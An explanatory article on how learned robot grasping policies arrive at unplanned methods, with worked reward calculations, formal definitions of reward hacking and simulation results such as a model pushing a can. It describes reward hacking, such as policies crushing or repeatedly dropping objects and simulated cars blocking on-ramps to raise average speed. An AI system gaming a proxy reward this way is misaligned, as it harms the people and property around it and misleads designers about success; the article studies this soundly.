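# Unexpected solutions in learned robot grasping and manipulation, and what they mean for predicting robot behaviour

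## How robots learn to grasp, and what makes a solution unexpected

Robotic manipulation is the use of robots to move objects, such as by picking them up, turning them over or putting them somewhere else. Much of it depends on grasping, which means holding an object firmly enough to lift it. For decades engineers wrote out how a robot should do this. Many robots now learn it by trial and error or from recordings of people, and a few have arrived at methods that nobody programmed or showed them. One arm knocked a bottle over before picking it up. Another pushed a can when grasping it would have seemed more natural. Such surprises matter in practice because anyone who uses a learned robot near glassware or people would like to know in advance what it will do.

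### One bin, two kinds of robot

Most of the explanation can use one example, in which an arm with a two-finger gripper has to take one object out of a jumbled bin. Factories call this task bin picking.

In a programmed system, people write the rule that leads from the sensor readings to the motion of the arm. *Pickalo* (Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example. A camera on the robot's wrist photographs the bin, and neural networks pick out each part and estimate its position and orientation. Software then scores a list of possible grasps, computed beforehand from a 3D model of the part. The score is a weighted sum of four terms: how close to straight down the gripper comes, how little the wrist has to turn, how reliable the position estimate is, and how high the part lies in the pile. The software chooses the highest-scoring grasp that the arm can carry out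 without hitting anything. The robot made up to 600 picks an hour this way, and 96–99% of its grasps succeeded. Only the perception uses machine learning, so anyone who reads the scoring formula can roughly predict that the arm will come down from above onto a part near the top of the pile.

The drawback is that a programmed picker has nothing to fall back on when none of its stored grasps will work. Töper, Yelvande and colleagues (2026), in *Picking Bins Empty*, tested such a system at Mercedes-Benz on three car parts, 50 to a bin. Of 231 grasps, 229 succeeded, but the bins had held 450 parts, so nearly half were left. The system stopped whenever every stored grasp would have caused a collision, often because the remaining parts lay against the side walls. A person would have nudged those parts away from the wall, but nobody had programmed the system to do that.

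A learned system replaces the written rule with a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. The best-known example for grasping is the policy that Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues built at Google and described in *QT-Opt* (2018). It takes in a camera image, outputs one small movement of the gripper, and repeats this with a new image for up to 20 steps. Engineers call this closed-loop control because fresh sensor readings determine each movement, whereas an open-loop system fixes its plan at the start and carries it out.

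The difference greatly affects what the robot can do. If the object slips, the next image shows it, and the gripper can let go and try again, which is called regrasping. The gripper can also push or tip the object first to make it easier to hold, which roboticists call pre-grasp manipulation. In Google's system, both are sequences of the same small moves rather than separate routines. So is every other way the gripper can move objects in a bin, including ways that no one has thought of.

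### Where the policy comes from

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to increase a number, the reward. Google's robots got 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end of the attempt, and 0 if it did not. That is an outcome reward, since it depends only on the result. A process reward also scores the steps on the way, for instance with a small bonus for lining up the fingers. (Google's robots also lost 0.05 for every step they took. This penalised slowness, though it favoured no particular way of being quick.) Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the expected total as large as possible:

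$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number that can make later rewards count for less. Seven robot arms supplied the data, making more than 580,000 grasp attempts over four months.

Imitation learning works from demonstrations. People steer the robot by remote control while a computer records what the cameras showed and how the arm moved, and training makes the recorded movements more probable under the policy. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) gives this objective alongside the one above. In slightly simplified form it is

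$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a,\ell)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid o,\ell)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of recordings, $o$ what the robot sensed, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the movements that the person made. Nothing in this formula checks whether an object left the bin. It measures resemblance to the demonstrator, habits and all, while the reinforcement learning formula measures results and contains no trace of how a person would do the job.

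Most of the general-purpose robot policies of the last three years are vision-language-action models. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, define these as systems that take images and a natural-language instruction and directly generate control commands. The definition excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. Builders start with a network trained on images and text from the web, so it has already learned something about the words in an instruction such as "take the blue sponge out of the bin" before it sees any robot data. They then train it on demonstrations. The model π0 used about 10,000 hours of them, according to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. Some teams add reinforcement learning at the end. One such method combined demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections,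 and more than doubled the work done per hour on the hardest of its tasks. Both the demonstrators and the reward may shape how such a model behaves, and it can be hard to tell which of them led to a particular behaviour.

Most of these manipulation models output a chunk of several movements and take in new images only when they plan the next chunk, so their control is only partly closed-loop. Robot makers also combine models. Google DeepMind (2026), for example, pairs its vision-language-action models with a separate reasoning model that plans tasks lasting several minutes. Kadam and Parsa note that two general Gemini models that Google introduced in autumn 2026 control robot arms in another way, by writing and running control code.

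### What the designer still decides

When a robot learns to grasp, people don't write the method, but they still make many other decisions. Kalashnikov and colleagues gave each robot one camera over its shoulder and two readings, for whether the gripper was open and how high it was. In one comparison on the physical robots, a policy with only the image succeeded 53% of the time, while a policy with all three inputs succeeded 70% of the time. The researchers let the robot move the gripper in any direction, turn it about the vertical axis, open it, close it, or end the attempt, but not tilt the gripper. They also chose about 1,000 training objects, put four to ten at a time in front of each robot, and limited each attempt to 20 steps.

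They also put hard bounds on the workspace so that the arm could not hit its surroundings. Small round objects sometimes rolled into corners beyond those bounds, where no policy could have picked them up. The bounds resemble a crude safety filter, a component that changes or blocks any policy command that would break a stated limit.

In imitation learning, designers choose demonstrations instead of a reward. They decide who steers the robot, with which objects and for how long, and whether to keep clumsy attempts in the data. They still choose the sensors, the permitted movements, and the time limit after which an attempt counts as a failure. Designers of a vision-language-action model make all these choices and also choose the pretrained network. If they add reinforcement learning, they must choose a reward too.

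Designers also choose where training happens. Kalashnikov and colleagues prototyped in simulation but trained the policies for their physical robots only on real data. Other teams train a policy in simulation and then run it on a physical robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer. This is one source of distribution shift, meaning any difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Even small differences can make a policy fail. Kadam and Parsa cite a test in which two models that had scored above 90% on a standard simulated benchmark fell to 0% when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions.

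### Four questions

People may mean quite different things when they call a robot's behaviour "unexpected" or "emergent". It helps to ask separately whether anyone programmed the behaviour, demonstrated it, specifically rewarded it or foresaw it. A way of doing the task is an unexpected solution, in the strict sense, if nobody did any of these.

When Google's policy was given toy blocks that fit together too tightly to grasp, it separated one from the rest and then picked it up. Irpan and Pastor (2018), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, stress that nobody engineered this behaviour by hand. Apparently nobody demonstrated it either, since the early training data came from simpler policies, either a script that lowered the open gripper at a random spot, closed it and raised it, or an older learned model that did not plan any pushing. The reward for lifting an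 object was 1, regardless of how the robot did it.

The fourth question goes the other way. Irpan and Pastor give the separating of clumped objects as a *reason* for using reinforcement learning, because a push pays off only later. The introduction to *QT-Opt* likewise mentions pushing and repositioning as things that such a system can do. So the behaviour was emergent, and its designers had hoped for it. (Some caution is in order, since researchers usually write introductions after they have seen the results. But the paper also cites earlier work that combined pushing with grasping, so the idea was around.)

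Whether anyone foresaw a behaviour also depends on how specifically one describes it. In 2018, one could reasonably predict that a robot would sometimes move an object before grasping it. Predicting that it would knock over the ketchup bottle was harder, but a person responsible for what stands next to the bottle needs that more specific prediction.

Other cases split differently. The fourth row of the table is an invented example; the rest come from the systems above.

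| Behaviour | Programmed? | Demonstrated? | Specifically rewarded? | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picker takes a part from the top of the pile, from above (Tarsi and colleagues) | Yes | No | No reward; a written score favours it | Yes |
| Policy separates tight-fitting blocks (Kalashnikov and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes, as a kind |
| Software finds an odd-looking grasp for a stuck part (Töper and colleagues) | No | No | In part: its score favours fingers that press from opposite sides | Not that particular grasp |
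| Policy copies an operator's habit of sliding sponges against the wall | No | Yes | No | No, if no engineer watched the recordings |

Cases like the sponge will become more common as the recordings grow to thousands of hours. Such cases may surprise the engineers, although they could have found the explanation in their own data.

An accidental success becomes a solution only when something in the training makes it more likely to happen again. Töper and colleagues saw some failed grasps free a stuck bin by accident, because the gripper shifted the parts into better positions. The answer to all four questions is no in this case, but it would be odd to call it a solution, because their software counted each of these grasps as a failure and had no way to make them more frequent.

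### Useful, odd, harmful

Unexpected solutions fall into roughly three classes. The first consists of useful solutions that a designer would have included if they had thought of them. Separating the blocks is similar, even if it was too foreseeable to count as unexpected.

Some unexpected solutions are odd but harmless. In dense clutter, Google's policy sometimes opened and closed the gripper repeatedly among the objects. It often grasped one eventually, and although Kalashnikov and colleagues list this behaviour among the failure cases, their main criticism is that it took time. The delay matters little in a laboratory, but a robot making 600 picks an hour has six seconds for each, so the same behaviour would be a real fault.

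Solutions in the remaining class defeat the purpose of the task or cause damage. They include reward hacking, in which the policy scores well on the reward but fails to do what the designer wanted. Suppose the bin holds ripe tomatoes and the robot is trained with Google's reward. Lifting a crushed tomato to the right height would earn the same reward of 1 as lifting a whole one. Ordinary failure is different because nothing in the training favours it. For example, Google's robots repeatedly lifted a toy octopus by one tentacle, and it slipped out after the policy ended the attempt, which earned a reward of 0.

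The class a behaviour falls in depends on the objects and surroundings as well as the motion. A robot that moves things from a bin to a box might let go of them 30 centimetres up, because that is quicker than lowering them. This is a small improvement if the object is a cushion, but a drinking glass would break, even though the arm moves in the same way and a reward for "object in the box" may be the same too. Google's set-up included a similar drop. To check whether a grasp had worked, the robot dropped the object back into the bin and compared photographs from before and after. The drop was a scripted part of the measurement and was sensible for plastic toys and toothbrushes, but it would have broken wine glasses. A statement that a policy is harmless is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the objects and the surroundings.

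### Three things one might predict

Predicting a robot's behaviour can mean predicting whether it will succeed, which method it will use, or what side effects it will cause, and a good prediction of one may not tell us about the others.

Success looks the simplest, but it needs a definition first. For Kalashnikov and colleagues it meant an object above a certain height at the end of the attempt. In *Grasp-MPC* (2025) the arm also had to return to its home position without dropping the object. The Mercedes-Benz picker succeeded in 99.1% of its grasps and removed 50.9% of the parts, and both figures are correct. (The higher one flatters the system somewhat, since it gave up before the hardest grasps.)

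Programmed and learned systems differ most in how predictable their methods are. An engineer can tell in advance which grasps the programmed picker might use, but may still not know whether it will get stuck halfway down the bin. With a learned policy, hundreds of trials often establish the success rate without showing whether the next attempt will involve a push, a second grip or neither. Google's 2018 policy succeeded in 96% of test grasps. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* gives the same percentage for humanoid robots that assembled car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories in 2026, but neither figure shows how the robots did it.

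Side effects are what a grasp does to anything other than the target object, such as neighbouring objects, the bin, the gripper or a hand in the way. Outcome rewards and success rates usually leave them out, but for some purposes they determine whether a policy is acceptable. *Grasp-MPC* excluded other closed-loop policies from its physical tests, regardless of their grasp success rates, because they had no collision avoidance and were prone to hit the shelf or the clutter around the target.

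## Why rewarding results produces methods nobody specified

Google's engineers rewarded the lift and deliberately left the method open. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, advise that a goal should specify "what we want to achieve, not how". This is sensible, since someone who could write out the "how" would hardly need to train anything, but it leaves the choice of method to an optimisation. In simple cases, one can do that optimisation by hand and see which method earns the most reward.

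### What training adds up

The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is the expected total reward that training tries to maximise, where a discount factor $\gamma$ can shrink later rewards. Any policy the robot can carry out is a candidate, and in practice training produces the best one it finds. Designers can therefore influence the method by changing the reward or what the robot is able to do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 26 anecdotes about surprising machine learning along similar lines. Some systems earned reward without doing the task as intended, and others broke constraints that the developers had thought firm. The paper also points out that the same optimisation process produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits, which is consistent with the objective having no term to distinguish a clever method from a cheat.

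One can write the total situation by situation:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}F^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$, the visit count, is how often the policy makes movement $a$ in situation $s$ (with later visits discounted), and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for doing so. Where $R$ is zero, the visit count doesn't affect the policy's value. So if the reward contains nothing about toppled bottles, a policy that topples a bottle on every attempt can have exactly the same value as one that never does. If toppling makes the lift even slightly more reliable, the policy that topples has the higher value. The same applies to any other method the reward leaves out.

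Writing about AI safety often makes a stronger claim. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that this is not obviously true. Such extremes are likely when optimisation drives the measured variables to unusual values, but less likely when those variables only have to reach plausible ones. Grasping seems to lie in between. The object only has to pass a fixed height, so the robot gains nothing by lifting it any higher. But training also maximises the *probability* of a lift, and a designer who would be happy with 90% cannot express that with a reward of 0 or 1. We should therefore expect extremes mainly where they make lifts more reliable. Grip force is a plausible candidate, because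 squeezing harder makes slips rarer.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related result with a model from economics. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang put a trained system in the worker's place. It divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let $w_i$ be the weight that the designer gives to quality $i$, $r_i$ its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ the degree to which the reward, as opposed to the designer's own aims, drives the system. The system then behaves as if the weights were

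$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward covers quality } i\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

They prove that effort on a quality the reward doesn't cover never exceeds what the designer would have chosen, and that the overall result is worse than it could have been. For example, suppose a designer cares equally about speed and care ($w=1$ for both), the reward covers only speed ($r=1$), and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The effective weights are then 1 for speed and 0.2 for care. If each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system puts 96% of its effort into speed, whereas the designer would have split it evenly.

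Wang and Huang's examples are language models. Whether the result carries over to a gripper depends on whether care uses up part of the fixed budget. Moving slowly past a wine glass takes time, so the model applies. But a gentle grasp is sometimes also more reliable, and then a reward for lifting produces gentleness too. The value of $\lambda$ also matters. A policy trained from scratch on reward alone learns about the designer's aims from nothing else, which amounts to $\lambda=1$ and no weight on care.

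### Tipping the bottle first

The following three examples are invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

A tall bottle stands in the bin. If the robot grasps it upright, it succeeds with probability 0.5 and needs 5 steps. If it tips the bottle over first, it succeeds with probability 0.9 but needs 10 steps. With a reward of 1 for a lift and a penalty of $c$ per step, a method that takes $n$ steps and succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected return of $p-cn$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of a step penalty, the expected return is $p\,\gamma^{n-1}$.

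| Pressure to be quick | Direct grasp | Tip first | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.90 | Tip first |
| Cost of 0.05 a step | 0.25 | 0.40 | Tip first |
| Cost of 0.08 a step | 0.10 | 0.10 | Equal |
| Cost of 0.09 a step | 0.05 | 0.00 | Direct grasp |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.35 | Tip first |
| Discount factor 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.04 | Direct grasp |

With the penalty of 0.05 per step that Google used, the robot should tip the bottle, although no part of the reward is for tipping. A designer who dislikes this might raise the penalty, but the quick direct grasp is the best policy only in the narrow range between 0.08 and 0.10. Above 0.10, both methods have negative values, and the best policy is to end the attempt at once and leave the bottle where it is.

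Discounting never makes giving up the best choice, because it shrinks the reward without taking it below zero. The switch is just as sharp, however. It comes at a discount factor of about 0.889, so a team that changed the setting from 0.90 to 0.88, perhaps to speed up training, would change the best method without meaning to. (Kalashnikov and colleagues compared step costs with heavier discounting, and the step cost did better.)

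### Aiming for the middle of a package

Here a robot with a suction cup has to pick up a transparent package 20 cm wide. The cup is 4 cm across and must land wholly on the package, so its centre has to come within 8 cm of the package's centre. Clear plastic is hard to see, and the robot's estimate of the position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the robot aims at a point $d$ centimetres from the centre, it succeeds with probability

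$$\Phi\left(\frac{8-d}{5}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{-8-d}{5}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Aiming at the centre gives about 89%. Aiming 5 cm to one side gives about 72%, because an error towards the near edge now easily takes the cup off the package.

Training would therefore favour aiming at the centre, even if nobody had specified it. The habit comes from the uncertainty as much as from the reward. With a camera that reduced the standard deviation to 1 cm, both aims would succeed more than 99.8% of the time, and even a small penalty per step could lead the robot to aim for the nearest part of the package. So an engineer who saw the habit in a robot handling clear packages might well be wrong to expect it in one trained on cardboard boxes, even with an identical reward.

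### Dropping a part until it lands well

A metal part lies awkwardly in the bin. The robot can pinch it and raise it a little, but a grasp firm enough to carry the part away succeeds only 40% of the time. If the robot lets the part fall, it lands in a good position with probability 0.3, and a grasp from there succeeds 95% of the time. A policy that keeps dropping the part until it lies well needs $1/0.3$ drops on average, or about 3.3. At a cost of $c$ a drop its value is

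$$0.95-\frac{c}{0.3}$$

If each drop reduces the reward by 0.05 to account for the time it takes, dropping the part until it lands well has an expected reward of about 0.78, nearly twice the 0.40 for a direct grasp. After a bad landing, the robot is back where it started and faces the same choice between 0.78 and 0.40, so dropping the part again is still the better option. The robot would drop about one part in six more than five times, which would look like a fault to a bystander.

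Suppose each drop also does damage, which the designer would value at 0.15 if asked. With the full penalty of 0.20 per drop, the dropping policy is worth about 0.28, and the direct grasp scores higher. But the penalty has to be roughly right. If the designer had guessed 0.10 for the damage, dropping would still have been worth 0.45, and the robot would have kept doing it. The direct grasp becomes the better method only when the total penalty passes 0.165 per drop.

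Pricing damage too low is one of several ways to get a reward wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification by Pan and others into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. In the bin, the low price for damage is misweighting. An ontological error puts one concept in place of another, for instance by rewarding the height of the gripper when the designer cares about the height of the part. A reward that covers damage to the target but omits the parts it lands on has too narrow a scope. (Whether real warehouse robots aim for the middle of clear packages, or drop things on purpose, is a question for the companies' own reports.)

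### When two rewards disagree

The dropping example contains two rewards, the one the robot trains on and the one the designer would have written with more thought. Researchers call these the proxy reward and the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the trouble between them. Two rewards with values $J_1$ and $J_2$ are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

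$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises one reward and lowers the other. If $\pi$ is the direct grasp and $\pi'$ is repeated dropping, the proxy reward rises from 0.40 to 0.78 while the true reward falls from 0.40 to 0.28, so these two rewards are hackable.

Leaving something out of a reward does not always have this effect. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the robot will never rank one result above another that the owner prefers. If it rewards only the attic, the robot will rank a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, and the owner would disagree. Roughly, an omission is safe if all the omitted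 things together matter no more than any single thing the reward includes. By that rule, a reward for lifting is safe in a bin of plastic toys, where the worst omitted damage is trivial, but not next to a shelf of glassware.

Their main theorem sets a much stricter condition. If the robot may choose from all policies, including those that pick movements partly at random, two rewards can be unhackable only when they rank every policy identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because $J$ is a weighted sum of visit counts, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of possible visit counts. Unless the two directions agree, some small change in behaviour raises $J$ under one reward and lowers it under the other. The result still holds if the robot may choose only from nearly optimal policies, or only from nearly deterministic ones.

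For a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward, provided that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplied that condition, which the original proof had used without stating. This is a modest point in favour of a programmed picker that chooses from a stored list of grasps.

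The theorem should probably worry someone who builds grasping robots less than it first appears to. It proves that a reversal exists, but not where it is, how large it is or whether training would ever reach it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts tiny reversals and policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Their example of such a policy is a dishwashing robot that also solves climate change. They also write that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Since practically every grasping reward is hackable in this sense, the label cannot help a designer choose between two of them.

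### Worse than what?

Later definitions add a standard of comparison. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind when writing the reward. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less *true* reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one. Under it, mediocre results don't count as reward hacking unless they are worse than the base policy's.

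One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of the rest. The proxy was average speed, which goes along with short journeys as long as people drive normally. The optimised cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway ran freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. On a scale where 0 would be ideal, the true score fell from −2.28 for the base policy to −57.38 for the optimised one.

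Their remedy is to penalise the policy for straying from the base policy, and they prove a lower bound on what it achieves:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_b)}\right)$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward $R$ over the base policy $\pi_b$. The right side is the improvement in the proxy $\tilde R$ minus a penalty. The penalty grows with $\chi^2$, a measure of how far the visit counts have moved from those of the base policy, and shrinks as the correlation $\rho$ between the rewards approaches 1. The $\sigma$ terms put the two rewards on a common scale. In the traffic simulator, training with this penalty gave a score of −1.15, better than the base policy's.

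The penalty applies to the situations a policy reaches, whereas developers of language models usually penalise differences in the choice of each action. The distinction mattered in a simulation of insulin dosing, where penalising differences in actions failed to improve on the base policy because repeatedly giving slightly smaller doses led to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range. Small deviations could add up in a similar way over a grasp of up to 20 steps.

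The bound covers only policies that stay within situations and movements that sometimes occur under the base policy, a condition the dropping example does not meet. Suppose the base policy is the direct grasp, which never drops anything. Under that policy the proxy and the true reward never differ, so their correlation is perfect, and a designer who checked the proxy against ordinary behaviour would have found nothing wrong with it. Dropping lies entirely outside what the base policy does, so the theorem gives no protection there.

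By this definition, repeated dropping is reward hacking, since its true value of 0.28 is below the 0.40 of the direct grasp. It is still better than having no robot, which would leave the part in the bin and give a value of 0. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls performance detrimental only if its value is below that of not deploying the agent. If the damage from each drop subtracted 0.30, repeated dropping would be worth −0.05 and would be detrimental.

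They are mainly concerned with far more powerful systems, for which they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A policy is more catastrophic the further it falls from the no-agent value towards this second value. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm but comes nowhere near it. For manipulation, the no-agent value is probably the useful reference point, because "the robot hacked its reward" and "we would have been better off without the robot" are separate findings, and reports of the first often leave readers to assume the second.

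### What the reward leaves unsettled

Prediction is harder in practice than in these examples, which gave the success probabilities, listed only two methods and assumed that training finds the better one. Before a robot has learned its task, the probabilities are unknown, other methods may be possible, and training may not find the best one.

The physics is usually the least certain part. If tipping the bottle led to a lift 70% of the time instead of 90%, its value at 0.05 a step would be 0.20, and the direct grasp would win. The friction of the label might account for the difference. Engineers can estimate such numbers in a simulator, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument about hackable rewards to inaccurate physics. If the robot may choose from all policies, any two models of the physics that do not rank the policies identically will rank some pair in opposite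 orders, unless one of the models scores all policies the same. Limiting the robot to a finite list of policies does not guarantee that this can be avoided, although it does for rewards.

The paper does give a rule for how much accuracy is enough, for rewards between 0 and 1 a step. Let $\delta$ be the largest error that the simulator makes, for any situation and movement, in the probabilities of what happens next. The simulator and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions as long as

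$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}<\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the left side is 10, so $\delta$ has to be below $\varepsilon/100$. In the bottle example, tipping was ahead by about 0.02 at that discount factor. Ruling out a reversal of that size requires the simulator's probabilities to be accurate to within 0.0002. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is a hundred times tighter. The rule describes the worst case, and actual reversals may be much smaller. Still, it shows why a narrow margin in simulation is weak evidence about the method a physical robot would learn.

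Small errors matter so much partly because the best method changes abruptly. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never act at random. The best policy for a given reward is the corner that lies farthest in the reward's direction. Turning that direction slightly usually leaves the best corner unchanged, but at some angle the best corner jumps to another, which may be a completely different method. The switch from tipping to direct grasping at a step cost of 0.08 is such a jump.

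The same picture explains why a policy can get better and then worse during training. At first, changes that increase the proxy reward also increase the true reward. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to continue along that face, which can reduce the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues looked for such a decline in small artificial worlds with randomly drawn rewards, and found it in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Stopping early, at a point they derived from an upper limit on how much the two rewards differ, prevented the decline every time. However, this method requires the designer to know that limit, and it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

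Training may also miss the best method. Most training improves a policy by small changes, and a half-learned trick often scores lower than not using the trick at all. In the bottle example at 0.05 a step, a clumsy tip that leads to a lift half the time scores 0, while the direct grasp scores 0.25. Tipping scores higher only once it works more than 75% of the time, and until then the reward pushes the policy back towards grasping the bottle upright. The direct grasp is then a local optimum, meaning it is better than all similar methods but worse than a more distant one. Simulated robots that could use a wall to help them grasp have also got stuck at a local optimum. Skalse and colleagues note that this makes learned behaviour less predictable, since a better training algorithm can suddenly get past the local optimum. They cite a simulated running robot that began cartwheeling, which beat earlier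 results by so much that it broke the simulator.

A reward can reinforce a method only after the robot has tried it. Kalashnikov and colleagues found that a policy moving at random succeeded too rarely to learn anything, so they began with their simple script. The script succeeded in 15–30% of its grasps but hardly varied its movements. In simulation, they used the same reward to train policies on 300,000 recorded movements from different sources. Data from the script alone led to 20% success, data from a half-trained policy alone to 37%, and an equal mixture of the two to 86%.

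Useful accidents can be rare, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a helpful push consists of four particular movements in a row, and random exploration produces each with probability 1 in 20. The push would then happen about once in 160,000 attempts, or three or four times in all the attempts that Google's robots made.

Process rewards can help with this, and one kind does so without changing which method is best. As *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recounts, Ng and others proved in 1999 that a designer may add a bonus of the form

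$$\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

for every move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, where $\phi$ is any score of how promising a situation looks, such as how close the fingers are to the object. Over a whole attempt the bonuses cancel except for the start and the end, so no detour can collect extra. Other bonuses lack this property. If the robot simply received 0.05 for every step with its fingers near the object, hovering there for all 20 steps would earn as much as a lift. The safe kind of bonus changes what the robot is likely to discover, and therefore often what it ends up doing, even though the best method on paper stays where it was.

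Imitation learning further weakens the link between reward and method. The policy that best fits the recordings uses each method as often as the demonstrators did. If people tipped the bottle in 5% of the recordings, that policy tips it 5% of the time, whether or not tipping works better. Predicting its method requires the recordings, and calculating step penalties doesn't help.

When designers then add reinforcement learning, they may include a penalty for departing from the imitated policy, and the two influences combine. For a simple choice between methods, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the standard measure of difference between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the ideal policy uses method $m$ with a frequency proportional to

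$$p_0(m)\,e^{J(m)/\beta}$$

where $p_0(m)$ is how often the imitated policy used it. Take the values 0.40 for tipping and 0.25 for the direct grasp, and set $\beta$ to 0.05. Tipping then rises from 5% of attempts to about 51%. With a weaker penalty it would take over almost completely. If the demonstrators never tipped a bottle, $p_0$ is zero and tipping stays at zero, however well it would have worked. (A neural network seldom gives any movement a probability of exactly zero, so a long enough training run might still get there.)

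## Simulation experiments in which robots pushed objects or used walls

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model in simulation to put a can beside a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can to the pot instead. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut, and they also saw it in tasks where the robot had to place one object to the left or right of another.

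### From grasping the can to pushing it

The model, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, takes in one camera image, the instruction and the state of the robot's joints, and outputs 25 movements at a time. It builds each movement from a vocabulary of 256 action tokens and gives every token a probability, so sampling from these probabilities produces varied attempts. It first learned to imitate 1,000 demonstrations of the can task, then trained by reinforcement learning in 1,000 simulated scenes from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of tasks for two-armed robots with randomised clutter, lighting and table height.

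In each scene the model makes eight attempts, and a program gives an attempt 1 if the task is complete and 0 if not. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the whole group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes every movement in a successful attempt more likely, including the pointless ones, and every movement in a failed attempt less likely.

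After learning by imitation, such models tend to repeat a narrow range of movements. Li and colleagues made three changes to widen that range. One was to raise the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its choices, from 1.0 to 1.6. If a movement has a probability of 1% at the lower temperature and its only alternative has 99%, the model picks the rare movement about 5% of the time at the higher one. A push that needs four such movements in a row becomes about 800 times as frequent.

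GRPO also limits how much one update can raise a movement's probability, and the researchers raised this limit from a factor of 1.2 to 1.28. Because the increases compound, a movement that starts at 1% needs about 22 updates to reach 50% under the old limit and about 16 under the new one.

They also discarded every group in which all eight attempts had the same result, because the formula gives those attempts no credit, and kept sampling until each group contained both successes and failures. About 7% of groups fail completely if every attempt has a 28% chance of success, compared with 91% if the chance is 1.2%.

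Each of these changes raised success by 10 to 15 percentage points on LIBERO-Long, a different set of simulated tasks. Those tests didn't measure how often the robot used each method, so they don't show whether the pushing depended on the extra exploration. Li and colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for departing from the policy learned by imitation, so nothing in the objective favoured grasping.

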